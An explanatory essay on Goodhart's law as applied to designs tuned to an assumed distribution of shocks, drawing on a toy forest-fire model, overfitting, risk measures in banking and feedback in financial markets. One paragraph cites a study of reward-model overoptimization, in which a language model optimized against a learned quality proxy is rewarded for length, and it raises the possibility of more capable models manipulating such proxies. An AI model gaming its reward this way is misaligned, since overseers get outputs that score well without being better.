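# Tuning a design to an assumed distribution of shocks as a form of Goodhart's law

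## Designs tuned to expected shocks and the four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control an outcome. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy, and later writers have applied it wherever people optimize a measurable stand-in (a proxy) for what they want (the goal). The physicist J. M. Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed the theory of highly optimized tolerance (HOT) in the late 1990s. It explains why power grids, computer networks and living organisms withstand familiar disturbances well but can fail catastrophically after small unfamiliar ones.

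Before building anything expensive, a designer estimates the probabilities of the shocks it will face, such as how high and how often a river floods, which lines on a grid fail, or where fires start. These estimates form the assumed distribution, P, and the designer puts the most protection where P puts the most risk. The finished system then meets shocks from the true distribution, Q, which may differ from P. A system tuned this way can do very well while P holds and very badly when it does not. This fragility may be a case of Goodhart's law, because the designer wanted good performance under Q but optimized expected performance under P instead, and that proxy failed when optimized. Whether the law describes the fragility correctly or only loosely resembles it depends on what each theory asserts.

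### A forest designed for its sparks

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, introduce their theory with a toy forest on a square grid of 32 by 32 sites. Each site either holds a tree or stands empty. Trees on adjacent sites, side by side or one above the other, belong to the same cluster. One spark then lands somewhere on the grid, and the designer knows in advance how probable each landing site is. A spark on an empty site does nothing. A spark on a tree burns that tree's entire cluster and stops at the empty sites around it. The designer wants as many trees as possible to survive, so the score for a layout is its yield:

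Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

Here ρ is the density, the share of sites that hold a tree, and ⟨f⟩ is the average share of sites that the fire burns. A full grid has a density of 1 and a yield of zero, because any spark burns every tree. An empty grid also yields zero, so only layouts between these extremes can have a positive yield.

If the designer plants trees at random, yield at first rises almost one for one with density, because the clusters are small and a fire burns few trees. At a critical density, one cluster spreads across the whole grid. Beyond that density, yield falls, and it approaches zero as the forest fills up. On a very large grid, if this giant cluster covers a share s of the sites, a spark hits it with probability s and then burns that share of the grid, so the yield at density ρ is ρ − s². The distribution of sparks doesn't affect the yield, because a random forest is the same everywhere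 on average.

The designer chooses where the gaps go, and the best choice depends heavily on the spark probabilities. In their main example, Carlson and Doyle set these probabilities using the tail of a bell curve along each axis. With their numbers, the probability of a spark falls by a factor of more than 100,000 across the grid in one direction and by a far larger factor in the other, so nearly all the sparks land near the upper left corner.

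A small example shows why firebreaks belong where sparks are likely. Suppose a block of 16 by 16 trees receives the spark with probability p, equally likely at any site in the block. With no firebreak, the expected loss is 256p trees. Clearing one column of 16 trees leaves blocks of 128 and 112 trees and reduces the expected loss to 113p. The firebreak therefore saves 143p trees on average but removes 16, so it raises the expected yield only if p is above about 0.11. At p = 0.5 it saves about 72 trees, and further cuts also raise the yield until four blocks of 49 to 64 trees remain. At p = 0.05 it saves only about 7 trees, so a designer who wants the highest yield leaves the block whole.

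Carlson and Doyle ran the optimization in two ways. In the first, they filled the grid with trees and searched for the best number and placement of straight horizontal and vertical cuts. In the second, which they compare to natural selection, they started from an empty grid and added trees one at a time, each at the site that gave the highest expected yield. This procedure optimizes only one step ahead and covers a tiny fraction of the possible layouts. Even so, the yield does not collapse when the density passes the critical value. It keeps climbing to a peak at a much higher density, and on the 32 by 32 grid it exceeds 0.9. The resulting forest consists of compact cells separated by clear barriers, and the cells are small where sparks are likely. Where sparks are rare, the trees stand in large unbroken blocks, and a fire there would burn a great many of them. Leaving those blocks whole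 is the right choice given P, because breaking them up would lower the expected yield.

Carlson and Doyle list four features of a HOT system. The first is high yield together with robustness to the uncertainties the designer planned for. The second is extreme sensitivity to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. A single tree planted by mistake in a firebreak lets the fire through into the next cell. A changed pattern of sparks can also do great harm because, as the review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) puts it, the optimized state reflects the spark distribution. The third feature is a specialized, regular layout that random planting would almost never produce. The fourth is a power law in the sizes of fires. The frequency of fires falls off with size only as a fixed power of it, so very large fires are rare but far more common than a bell curve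 would allow. The optimization produces this heavy tail by trading the size of each cell against the chance of a spark in it, even though the spark distribution is nothing like a power law.

Carlson and Doyle regard the power law as the least important of the four features, although it first drew physicists to complex systems. The first two features matter most for the comparison with Goodhart's law, particularly the fact that they occur together. The journal version of the letter, *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), reports that even small amounts of design lead to HOT states, and so to both features.

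The model's limits restrict how far its lesson applies. Carlson and Doyle say that it represents no particular system and has at best a remote connection with forest management. It also has a technical flaw, which a later paper, *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes*, calls a pathology of the lattice. Because a firebreak is a line through an area, it takes up a smaller share of the trees on a larger grid. On a grid 10,000 sites wide, 100 evenly spaced firebreaks in each direction would take up about 2 percent of the forest, and no fire could burn more than about one ten-thousandth of it. A designer could then get near-perfect yield for any distribution of sparks and would hardly need P. Tuning matters only when protection is scarce, as it is on the 32 by 32 grid, where a single full-length cut takes up 3 percent of the forest and the designer must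 choose which areas to protect.

### Goodhart's sentence and what others made of it

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary aggregates, which measure the amount of money in the economy, to achieve low inflation. Each bank tended to pick the aggregate that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. Britain changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, the reprint of his 1975 conference paper, calls the experience that followed troublesome. By 1975 many of the old relationships had failed. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973 and 1974 would explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the failures seemed worst for exactly those aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets.

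Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In his later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the sentence as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. Others took it more seriously than he had, and the best-known version today is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

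Goodhart also explains the effect through people's incentives. When the authorities change how they control something, the people they control change their behaviour because they now have a reason to hit the target. The authorities have their own reason to show success, and may adjust their conduct or ignore what is happening. Sparks don't respond to incentives, so applying Goodhart's law to the forest requires a broader version than the one he had in mind.

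In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their formal setting, a goal function G gives each possible state of the world its true value, and a proxy function M gives it a score. The person in charge, whom they call the regulator, cannot act on G and so keeps only the states whose proxy score reaches some threshold c. Optimization pressure is how far the search for a better score has gone, and raising c increases it. They distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, which they acknowledge do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

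Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, the states with the highest scores tend to have both high value and large positive errors. If value and error are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, a state that scores 4 has an expected value of only 2. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a basketball team that recruits on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest recruits will on average be less exceptional in ability than in height. The effect is unavoidable with any imperfect proxy, but it is mild, since in this simple case a higher score still means a better state on average.

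In extremal Goodhart, selecting on the proxy leads into a region where the proxy's old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, model insufficiency, the regulator learns an approximation that is good enough over the observed range, and optimization then leaves that range. Suppose true value is x − 0.01x² and all observations lie between 0 and 5. The straight line x fits them with an error of at most 0.25, but a regulator who trusts the line and pushes x to 100 expects a value of 100 and gets zero. In the second, a change in regime, the regulator may have learned the correct relationship for the observed region, but a different process governs the region beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest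 part of the atmosphere. A finer model of the same relationship could fix the first problem, but more data from below the boundary would not show what happens above it.

Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator acts on the world instead of only selecting from it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that carrying an umbrella will not bring rain, however reliably the two go together. Manheim and Garrabrant give an example closer to engineering, in which a developer uses measured wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many in one place that they slow the wind. Causal Goodhart requires neither uncertainty nor error. The developer's measurements were accurate, and the developer may have fully understood the physics, but building the windmills made the old figures invalid.

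Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. The standard illustration is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. According to Demski and Garrabrant, most people who cite Goodhart's law have this kind in mind, and it is also the closest of the four to the monetary case. They add that, as a rough ordering, regressional effects tend to appear first as optimization increases, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones.

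### The claim in symbols

To apply these definitions to tuned systems, one has to say what plays the part of a state. The options that the designer compares are designs: layouts of firebreaks, heights of levees, allocations of spare capacity. Write d for a design, x for a shock, and L(d, x) for the loss that design d suffers when shock x arrives. The proxy is expected loss under the assumed distribution, and the goal is expected loss under the true one:

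R_P(d) = Σₓ P(x) L(d, x)

R_Q(d) = Σₓ Q(x) L(d, x)

Low values are good in both cases, so Manheim and Garrabrant's M corresponds to −R_P and their G to −R_Q. A tuned design is one that minimizes R_P. An untuned design makes no use of P, as when a designer gives every part of the system equal protection. The gap of a design is the difference between its two expected losses:

gap(d) = R_Q(d) − R_P(d) = Σₓ [Q(x) − P(x)] L(d, x)

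The forest fits this scheme if the loss is 1 minus the share of sites that still have a tree after the fire. Firebreaks add the same amount to this loss wherever the spark lands, so they cancel out of the gap, which depends only on the trees burned.

In the formula for the gap, the bracket measures how far the true probabilities differ from the forecast, and the loss L(d, x) shows how unevenly the design's weaknesses are spread over the possible shocks. Suppose there are only two shocks, A and B, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under P and 0.5 each under the true distribution Q. A design that loses 1 under A and 9 under B has an expected loss of 1.8 under P and 5 under Q, a gap of 3.2. A design that loses 4 under either shock has no gap, whatever the true probabilities are, but anyone who believed P would have rejected it because its expected loss of 4 is higher than 1.8.

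Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect requires that optimization cause a statistical relationship between proxy and goal to collapse, so a gap alone is not enough. For designs, this means that ordinary designs with low R_P also tend to have low R_Q, but that this pattern fails among the designs selected by a hard search for low R_P. If the world changed after the designer had finished, and every design became worse to the same degree, that would be a forecasting error but not a Goodhart effect. The claim therefore depends on how the search affects the relation between the two losses, and also on which designs count as ordinary, which the definition does not specify.

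Demski and Garrabrant come close to the claim in their discussion of extremal Goodhart. They say that a decision-maker can in principle avoid the problem by choosing according to a probability distribution that reflects the possible risks well enough. They then ask whether one can trust such a distribution to account for the problems with proposals that somebody has optimized to score well under it. They are discussing a decision-maker's prior beliefs, not firebreaks, but a tuned design is also a proposal optimized to score well under a distribution, in this case P.

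There are four views of how tuning a design to P relates to Goodhart's law. The first is that P is a proxy the designer has pushed too far, which makes tuning a case of extremal Goodhart. The second is that building to P changes the shocks that arrive, as the windmills change the wind, which would make the failure causal. The third is HOT's own account, in which the designer trades robustness to unplanned shocks for performance, possibly knowingly, and need not be wrong about any proxy. The risk-averse forest in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* fits this view. The fourth is that the two problems should not share a name. In the formulas above, the loss function L is correct and only the probabilities are wrong, whereas in the usual examples of a bad target, such as the cobra bounty, the objective scores outcomes differently from how its author values them. People who hold this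 view call the first problem distribution shift and the second reward misspecification, and they expect the two to need different remedies.

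## The case that an assumed distribution is a proxy pushed too far

On the extremal reading of Goodhart's law, a low expected loss under P goes with a low expected loss under Q among ordinary designs, but not among designs selected by a hard search. If this account is right, the search causes the fragility, and designs chosen without regard to P should not suffer from it.

### Random and tuned forests under changed sparks

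The toy forest supports both parts of this account. The distribution of sparks does not affect the average yield of a random forest, so ranking random forests of different densities by their average R_P gives the same order as ranking them by their average R_Q.

The assumed distribution, P, is a poor guide once the designer has tuned the layout to it. Carlson and Doyle report that if sparks fall evenly on a forest optimized for a bell curve, the frequency of fires rises in proportion to their size. Evenly spread sparks hit each cluster in proportion to its area, so a cluster of 200 trees is ten times as likely to burn as a cluster of 20. If the layout contains about as many large clusters as small ones, large fires outnumber small ones. The designer had left the large clusters where sparks were very rare under P, which no longer protects them when the sparks move.

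Carlson and Doyle's letter gives this result without a derivation, and another version of the model gives a milder one. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* models the forest as a continuous area divided into patches, with the best patch size proportional to the local density of sparks raised to the power −2/3. If sparks follow the two-dimensional bell curve the designer assumed, a fire 100 times larger than another is 100,000 times rarer. The same formulas imply that if sparks fall evenly on those patches, the larger fire is only 100 times rarer. Large fires remain rarer than small ones in this version, but they are 1,000 times as common relative to small ones as the designer planned.

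Suppose P puts 99 percent of the sparks in the western half of a large forest and 1 percent in the eastern half. If the optimal patches in the west hold 100 trees, the −2/3 rule gives optimal patches of about 2,140 trees in the east. A designer who ignored P and used the same total length of firebreak to make equal patches would get about 270 trees in each.

| Layout | Expected fire if 99% of sparks fall in the west | Expected fire if sparks fall evenly |
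|---|---|---|
| Equal patches (untuned) | 270 trees | 270 trees |
| Tuned patches | 120 trees | 1,120 trees |

Tuning the forest to an assumed distribution of sparks, P, cuts the expected fire size by more than half when the sparks follow P. When the sparks fall evenly instead, the expected fire is about four times as large as in the untuned forest.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that typical options avoid the extremal Goodhart effect, but that optimizing too hard takes the decision-maker outside the typical range. The specialized layouts of highly optimized tolerance (HOT) are atypical in this sense.

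A rare design can still be robust. If P is even, the best layout in a large forest consists of equal cells, which random planting would almost never produce. Yet a fire in this layout burns one cell wherever the spark lands, so its gap is close to zero. The gap appears only when the search produces uneven protection, which it does when P is uneven. The extremal reading therefore has to be based on how the selected designs are unusual, not just on their rarity.

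If designers go wrong by pushing the proxy too far, pushing it less should help. Carlson and Doyle mention that engineers commonly aim for less than the peak yield, and illustrate this with a slightly thinner forest. But they present this as protection against design flaws and multiple sparks, not specifically against a wrong P. The thinner forest still has its smallest clusters where sparks are most likely under P.

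### Fitting a design to a small sample

A real designer usually has to estimate P from records, and a short record produces a gap even if the world never changes. Machine learning has the same problem under the name of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. Their goal G is performance on the unknown distribution D that generates the data, and their proxy M is performance on the training set S:

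G(ω) = −E_D[L(x, ω)]

M(ω) = −(1/|S|) Σ L(x, ω), summed over the examples x in S

ω stands for the model's parameters and L for its loss on an example. If ω is instead a design, x a shock, D the true distribution Q, and S the record from which the designer takes P, these two lines are −R_Q and −R_P. So when a designer uses past frequencies as P, tuning and overfitting are the same mathematical problem.

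The two-part forest shows how much harm this can do. Suppose sparks are equally likely in the west and the east, but the designer has records of only five fires. With probability 3/8, at least four of the five started in the same half. If four started in the west, the designer estimates an 80 percent chance of a spark there and 20 percent in the east, and builds patches of 100 trees in the west and about 250 in the east. The designer expects a fire to burn 130 trees on average, but the true figure is 176. Equal patches with the same length of firebreak would have lost 151, so the designer would have done better to ignore the records, even though the distribution of sparks never changed. With probability 1/16, all five fires started in the same half, and an optimizer that used the observed frequencies as probabilities would put no firebreaks in the other half.

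Overfitting in the usual sense requires only that a model do better on its training data than on new data. The forest is a stronger case, because the search made performance under Q worse in absolute terms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimizing the proxy beyond some point is useless for the goal, and a strong version, under which it does harm.

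Machine-learning practitioners have standard defences against the strong version. In early stopping, they hold back some data from training and stop when the loss on that data begins to rise, even if the training loss is still falling. They also penalize extreme parameter values or add noise, which makes it harder for the model to fit accidents in the sample. If tuning to P is the same phenomenon, a designer could use similar methods, such as holding back some of the flood records and checking each round of refinement against them.

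More pressure on a proxy does not always end in failure, even in overfitting, where the case for a Goodhart effect is clearest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to what machine-learning researchers call double descent, in which the loss on new data falls, then rises, then falls again as the training loss goes down. Very large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still perform well on new data.

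Some people extend the argument from machine learning to society, comparing a firm that cuts slack from its supply chain to the designer of the forest. Suppose a firm holds six days of stock, just enough to have covered the longest delay in its last 100 deliveries. If delays keep following the same distribution, each later delivery has a 1 in 101 chance of a longer delay than any of those 100, so a firm with one delivery a day should expect three or four stoppages in the following year. The comparison may still be too simple. Researchers can watch the loss on held-back data start to rise as training continues, whereas a firm has only one history and can't easily tell whether a stoppage came from too little slack or from a change among its suppliers.

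### Choosing the best of many estimates

Choosing the design with the lowest estimated loss produces a gap between estimated and actual loss, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten levee designs all have a true expected loss of 10, and the designer's estimates of those losses contain independent bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 6.9, but the design chosen will still have an expected loss of 10. With 100 such designs, the lowest estimate averages about 5.0, and the true expected loss is still 10. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and it is the regressional kind of Goodhart effect.

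In choosing an investment portfolio, a small estimation error can lead to a large bet. Harry Markowitz's standard method decides how much of each asset to hold from estimates of average returns, their variances and their correlations. Suppose two assets both return 5 percent on average, with the same variance and a correlation of 0.99. With correct estimates, the optimizer splits the money equally. If the estimated returns are instead 5.1 and 4.9 percent, and betting against an asset is allowed, the optimizer puts 249 percent of the money into the first and bets 149 percent against the second. In 1989 Richard Michaud described such optimizers as maximizers of estimation error, because they put more money into assets whose returns the investor has overestimated and whose risks they have underestimated.

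Demski and Garrabrant think the regressional effect looks like the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. A designer who knows how much true losses vary between designs, and how large the estimation errors are, can pull each estimate towards the average before choosing. In the levee example, where the designs do not differ, the correction would pull every estimate to 10. But the designer has to assume a distribution for the errors, and this further assumption may be wrong.

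In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's basic model, the measure is the goal plus an independent error, and someone keeps only the options with the highest scores. The effect of this selection depends heavily on how the goal and the error are distributed. If both follow bell curves, the correlation between score and goal among the selected options falls to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution with mean 0.1, the expected value of the goal is about 0.9 for every score above 1, so selecting for still higher scores achieves nothing. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative, and further selection does harm.

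El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for such thick-tailed errors. If the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, selecting a group smaller than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. Their corresponding condition for bell-curve errors allows selection down to roughly one option in 50 billion.

The assumption that the error is independent of the goal is weak for tuned designs. A design whose losses are rare but enormous will often show no losses in a short record, so the worst designs can have the largest errors in their favour. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a worst case of such dependence, in which the thickness of the error's tail depends on the true value. The error still averages zero, yet the expected value of the goal can fall without limit as selection tightens. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises Goodhart's law without assuming independence.

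### A risk measure that fails when investors optimize it

Finance provides a clear mathematical example of a measure that works well until someone optimizes it. Regulators require banks to hold capital against possible losses, and one standard measure of those losses is Value-at-Risk (VaR). The 99 percent VaR of a position is the smallest amount that its loss has at least a 99 percent chance of not exceeding. Expected shortfall (ES) at 97.5 percent is the average loss over the worst 2.5 percent of cases. Wang (2021) notes in *Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization* that the Basel rules for banks replaced 99 percent VaR with 97.5 percent ES, while the European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers kept VaR.

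Consider a position that loses 100 with a small probability and nothing otherwise.

| Probability of losing 100 | Expected loss | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.9 | 0 | 36 |
| 1.1% | 1.1 | 100 | 44 |

A position with a 0.9 percent chance of losing 100 loses nothing in 99.1 percent of cases, so its 99 percent VaR is zero. If the chance of that loss is 1.1 percent, the position loses nothing in only 98.9 percent of cases, and VaR jumps to 100. The two positions are almost equally dangerous, and their expected loss and expected shortfall differ only modestly.

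Few positions would be this close to the limit by accident, but an investor who minimizes VaR has a reason to choose them. Suppose the investor must raise 2 by accepting possible future losses, as an insurer does when it sells a policy. Each unit of expected loss raises one unit of money, and no loss may exceed 100. Accepting a certain loss of 2 gives a VaR of 2. Accepting a loss of 100 in 1 percent of cases and about 1.01 in the rest also raises 2 but gives a VaR of only 1.01, because VaR does not depend on the size of the loss in the worst 1 percent of cases. If the probability of those cases turns out to be 1.1 percent, VaR is 100. An investor who minimized ES would take the certain loss of 2, because the 97.5 percent ES of the other position is already about 41 under the investor's own model.

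*Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018) proves that this pattern is general. It studies the gap for an investor's best position under an assumed model, using a risk measure in place of expected loss. It calls a risk measure robust if the gap shrinks to zero as the true model approaches the assumed one. Wang later calls this property robustness against optimization. VaR generally fails this test in the paper's three investment problems. In one, the investor can push VaR down without limit, so no best position exists. In the other two, the optimized position almost always has a jump exactly at the quantile that VaR measures, and an arbitrarily small error in the model can move a large loss across it. ES generally passes under mild conditions.

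Statisticians had earlier compared the two measures on the same fixed position, and some concluded that VaR was more robust. Embrechts and colleagues object that a bank chooses its positions after the regulator has chosen the measure, so in practice the bank would hold different positions under each measure. VaR is stable on most positions that nobody chose for their VaR, but not on the positions that minimize it. This is very close to Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect. Wang presents the work as a Goodhart's law for risk measures and adds a second law, that all risk measures get worse when used as regulatory targets, but some, VaR in particular, get much worse than others.

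More data help little. Wang simulated investors who estimate a model from a sample and then optimize for it, repeating the simulation 10,000 times at each sample size. When the true losses followed an exponential distribution, the average squared gap for VaR changed little as the samples grew to 200 observations, and it was orders of magnitude larger than the gap for ES. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but many estimates will still err slightly in the dangerous direction, and for a position with a jump, a small error of that kind is as bad as a large one.

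A natural remedy is to minimize the worst VaR over all models within some distance ε of the assumed one. Embrechts and colleagues solve one such problem and find that VaR becomes robust in their sense. The best position still has a big loss at a small probability, but the jump to that loss now lies ε further out. This protects the investor against model errors smaller than ε, but a slightly larger error can still expose them to the big loss.

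Wang argues that banks did hold positions of this kind. Between February 2006 and September 2007, UBS increased its investment in top-rated collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of loans, more than tenfold. Its risk systems treated these securities as almost riskless even though they paid a premium. AIG sold protection against losses on the safest layers of similar securities, and in August 2007 the head of the responsible division said he could hardly imagine losing one dollar on those deals. Both episodes show that large firms exposed themselves to losses their models put at almost zero and treated the premium as riskless income. They don't show that anyone was minimizing VaR as the theorem assumes, and both firms also relied on credit ratings and their own forecasts. When many banks follow the same limit, their trades may also change the market, which would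 be a causal effect rather than an extremal one.

These results do not carry over to the forest, because the proxy there is expected loss, which does not jump as a quantile can. If no shock can cause a loss above 1, and Q differs from P only by moving one percentage point of probability from some shocks to others, the expected loss of any design changes by at most 0.01. Wang reports that expected utility, which is closely related to expected loss, is robust in the same way as ES. A large gap between planned and actual loss in the forest therefore requires a change in the sparks that is large, or at least large relative to a very small planned loss. In the earlier example, moving one percentage point of sparks from west to east raises the tuned forest's expected fire from 120 trees to 141, whereas moving 49 points raises it to 1,120. Even ES is not robust if the possible errors include distributions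 with an infinite average loss, and Embrechts and colleagues point out that such models appear in work on operational risk and climate change.

Engineers sometimes use a target that resembles VaR. A rule that a levee must hold back the flood with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year sets a limit at the 99 percent quantile. Builders get no credit under the rule alone for limiting the damage from a slightly higher flood. A design that just meets such a rule at the lowest cost can be fragile to small errors in P, in the way Embrechts and colleagues describe.

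### The objection that no one games the measure

Some critics accept all of this but deny that overfitting is the same as Goodhart's law. The usual examples of the law involve people who exploit a measure on purpose, such as the cobra breeders, and there are no such people in a set of training data or a record of floods. On this view, overfitting resembles one mechanism behind the law, but the law covers much more.

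The critics are right that overfitting and Goodhart's law are not identical. But the extremal reading depends only on the weaker claim that overfitting is one kind of Goodhart effect, which the objection does not address. Only one of the four kinds in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification involves adversaries. The objection is stronger against anyone who uses Goodhart's own account, in which the people under control change their behaviour.

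There is also evidence that a proxy can fail under pressure without any gaming. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies the effects of optimizing a language model's answers against a learned proxy for their quality. For example, if longer answers tend to be better only because they are more informative, the proxy may reward length itself, and selection then favours long answers that are no better. According to the paper, its models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy strategically, so its results probably don't include adversarial effects, and its findings may not hold for models capable of such manipulation.

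In the VaR example, a trader who wants to hide a large loss from the regulator and an honest investor who minimizes VaR can choose exactly the same position, so the position alone does not reveal whether anyone is gaming the measure. The remedy depends on which of them chose it. The honest investor will welcome a measure that counts the hidden loss, while the trader will look for whatever the new measure leaves out. A levee designer is in the honest investor's situation and benefits from more flood records, because floods do not change in response to the levee's design standard.

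## The case that the design changes the shocks it was tuned to

Some shocks change in response to a design. In Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example, the developer measures the wind at a site and then builds windmills that slow it. Suppose each windmill slows the wind across the whole site by 1 percent of its original speed, and that power is proportional to the cube of wind speed. From the old measurements, the developer expects 50 windmills to produce 50 times as much power as one. They actually produce about 6 times as much, less than 10 windmills would have produced. Total power is highest with 25 windmills.

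On the causal reading, tuned designs fail in the same way. Write Q₀ for the distribution of shocks before the designer builds anything and Q_d for the distribution once design d is in place. The gap then has two parts:

gap(d) = Σₓ [Q₀(x) − P(x)] L(d, x) + Σₓ [Q_d(x) − Q₀(x)] L(d, x)

The first sum is the forecasting error, and the second is the effect of the design on the shocks it faces. If the designer knows the original distribution of shocks exactly, then P = Q₀ and the first sum is zero, but the second can still be large, and longer records of the original shocks would not reduce it.

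Manheim and Garrabrant attribute causal failures to a mistaken or missing understanding of cause and effect, or to a lack of foresight. So a designer can be right about the old relationship and still overlook how building the design will change it. A designer who could work out Q_d for every possible design, and chose the one with the lowest expected loss under its own Q_d, would be optimizing the goal itself rather than a proxy.

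### Risk models in a market that reacts to them

In finance, the people who forecast a risk also trade on their forecasts. Danielsson (2000), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, says that most risk models treat the risk manager as a meteorologist, who can forecast the weather but not change it. This assumption does little harm in calm markets, where many participants trade for different reasons and their trades largely cancel out. In a crisis, many of them sell the same risky assets at once, and prices stop behaving as they did in the data behind the models. Economists call this kind of risk endogenous because the participants' actions create or change it, unlike exogenous risk, which comes from outside the system and is the same whatever the participants do.

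Danielsson presents his argument as a corollary to Goodhart's law. The 2000 version reads: "A risk model breaks down when used for its intended purpose." In the revised *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001), Danielsson changed the ending to "when used for regulatory purposes". The narrower wording is easier to defend, because he accepts in the 2000 paper that risk models are reliable in stable periods, especially for shocks specific to one firm. Both versions also state Goodhart's law more strictly than Goodhart did. Goodhart said that a regularity will "tend to" collapse, but Danielsson paraphrases him as saying that it will break down.

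Danielsson gives two historical examples, the first of which did not directly involve regulation. Before the 1987 stock market crash, many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by trading futures contracts as prices move. It worked while futures markets functioned normally. In the crash, the institutions using it all tried to make the same trades, the futures markets stopped working properly, and the attempted selling made the crisis worse.

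The second example is the Russian crisis of 1998, which followed about five years of low volatility. By then most financial institutions used similar risk models, and regulation often gave them similar limits. When volatility for some assets jumped from 16 to 40, many firms breached their limits and moved into safer assets at the same time. This pushed prices further and made risky assets harder to sell.

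A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a shared rule can enlarge a shock. Suppose an outside event lowers prices by x percent. The fall forces some holders to sell, which lowers prices again by a fraction k of the first fall, and so on. The total fall is

x + kx + k²x + … = x / (1 − k)

With k = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.11, and an initial fall of 4 percent grows to 4.4 percent. If many firms adopt the same risk rule and k rises to 0.6, the multiplier is 2.5, and the same initial fall grows to 10 percent. A bank that set aside capital based on the old data could cover less than half of its loss.

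Newer data from calm markets may not show the change. Suppose the rule forces sales only when the initial fall exceeds 3 percent. Initial falls of 1 and 2 percent will still end at about 1.1 and 2.2 percent, as they did before the rule spread, and the first sign that k has risen will be a crash. Each firm also has little reason to hold back, because if 100 equal firms together raise k from 0.1 to 0.6, each adds only 0.005.

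The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. People's behaviour depends on the policy they live under, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not predict the effects of another. For example, suppose every past tax cut lasted a year and households spent 20 percent of the money. If the government makes the next cut permanent, households will probably spend more of it, because they expect the extra income to last. Danielsson says risk modelling resembles the economics Lucas criticized, because its equations for people's behaviour stay the same when people observe and use them. The Lucas critique depends on people revising their plans, so it does not explain the windmills. The causal reading covers both cases.

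### How unstable the forecasts were

Danielsson also tested how well standard models had forecast VaR in the 1990s. He counted the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast 99 percent VaR and divided by the number expected from an accurate model. The ideal score is 1, and he suggests 0.8 to 1.2 as an acceptable range. He tested four types of model, each fitted to three lengths of past data, on six series, including American shares, bonds and oil. Only 18 of the 72 scores fall within the range, and the scores run from 0.35 to 2.25. For the S&P 500 share index, one common model scored 1.46 when fitted to the previous 300 days and 0.91 when fitted to the previous 2,000.

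The forecasts also varied a great deal over time. With 300 days of data, the same model's forecast of the 99 percent VaR for the S&P 500, the loss that should be exceeded on one day in a hundred, ranged from about 1 percent to 7.5 percent. The highest forecast was larger than the worst fall in all 2,527 days, which was 7.1 percent. According to Danielsson, it was not uncommon for VaR forecasts to double overnight and then fall back.

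Correlations between markets were unstable too. Danielsson cites a study in which the correlation between American and German markets was 0.09 when both were rising and 0.52 when both were falling. An investor relying on the first figure would have expected holdings in one market to offset losses in the other far more than they did in a downturn.

These results show that P was often wrong, but not that using the models had changed the market. A poor weather model could score just as badly without affecting the weather. The two crises are more direct evidence that using the models changed the market, but Danielsson does not estimate how far prices would have fallen if firms had followed different rules. A later paper, *Model risk and the implications for risk management* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014), also warns that risk forecasts are especially unreliable during crises. This unreliability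 is consistent with the models changing the market, but it could have other causes.

### Common models and AI in finance

Regulation can make firms more alike. Danielsson points out in *The paradox of perfect supervision* that most banks now use the standard models of Basel III, the current international banking rules, and so identify the same risks in the same assets. After a large shock, the rules require each bank to reduce its risk, which means selling into a falling market. Selling is prudent for one bank but worsens the crisis when they all do it. He recommends that regulators encourage variety among institutions instead of trying to measure every risk more precisely. In the calculation above, variety would lower k.

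AI may have the opposite effect. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) expect AI to speed up the adoption of the best methods for measuring risk. Each firm would measure its risks better, but firms and authorities would interpret shocks more similarly, and regulation would push firms to react in the same way. A firm could therefore forecast the initial shock x more accurately while k rose.

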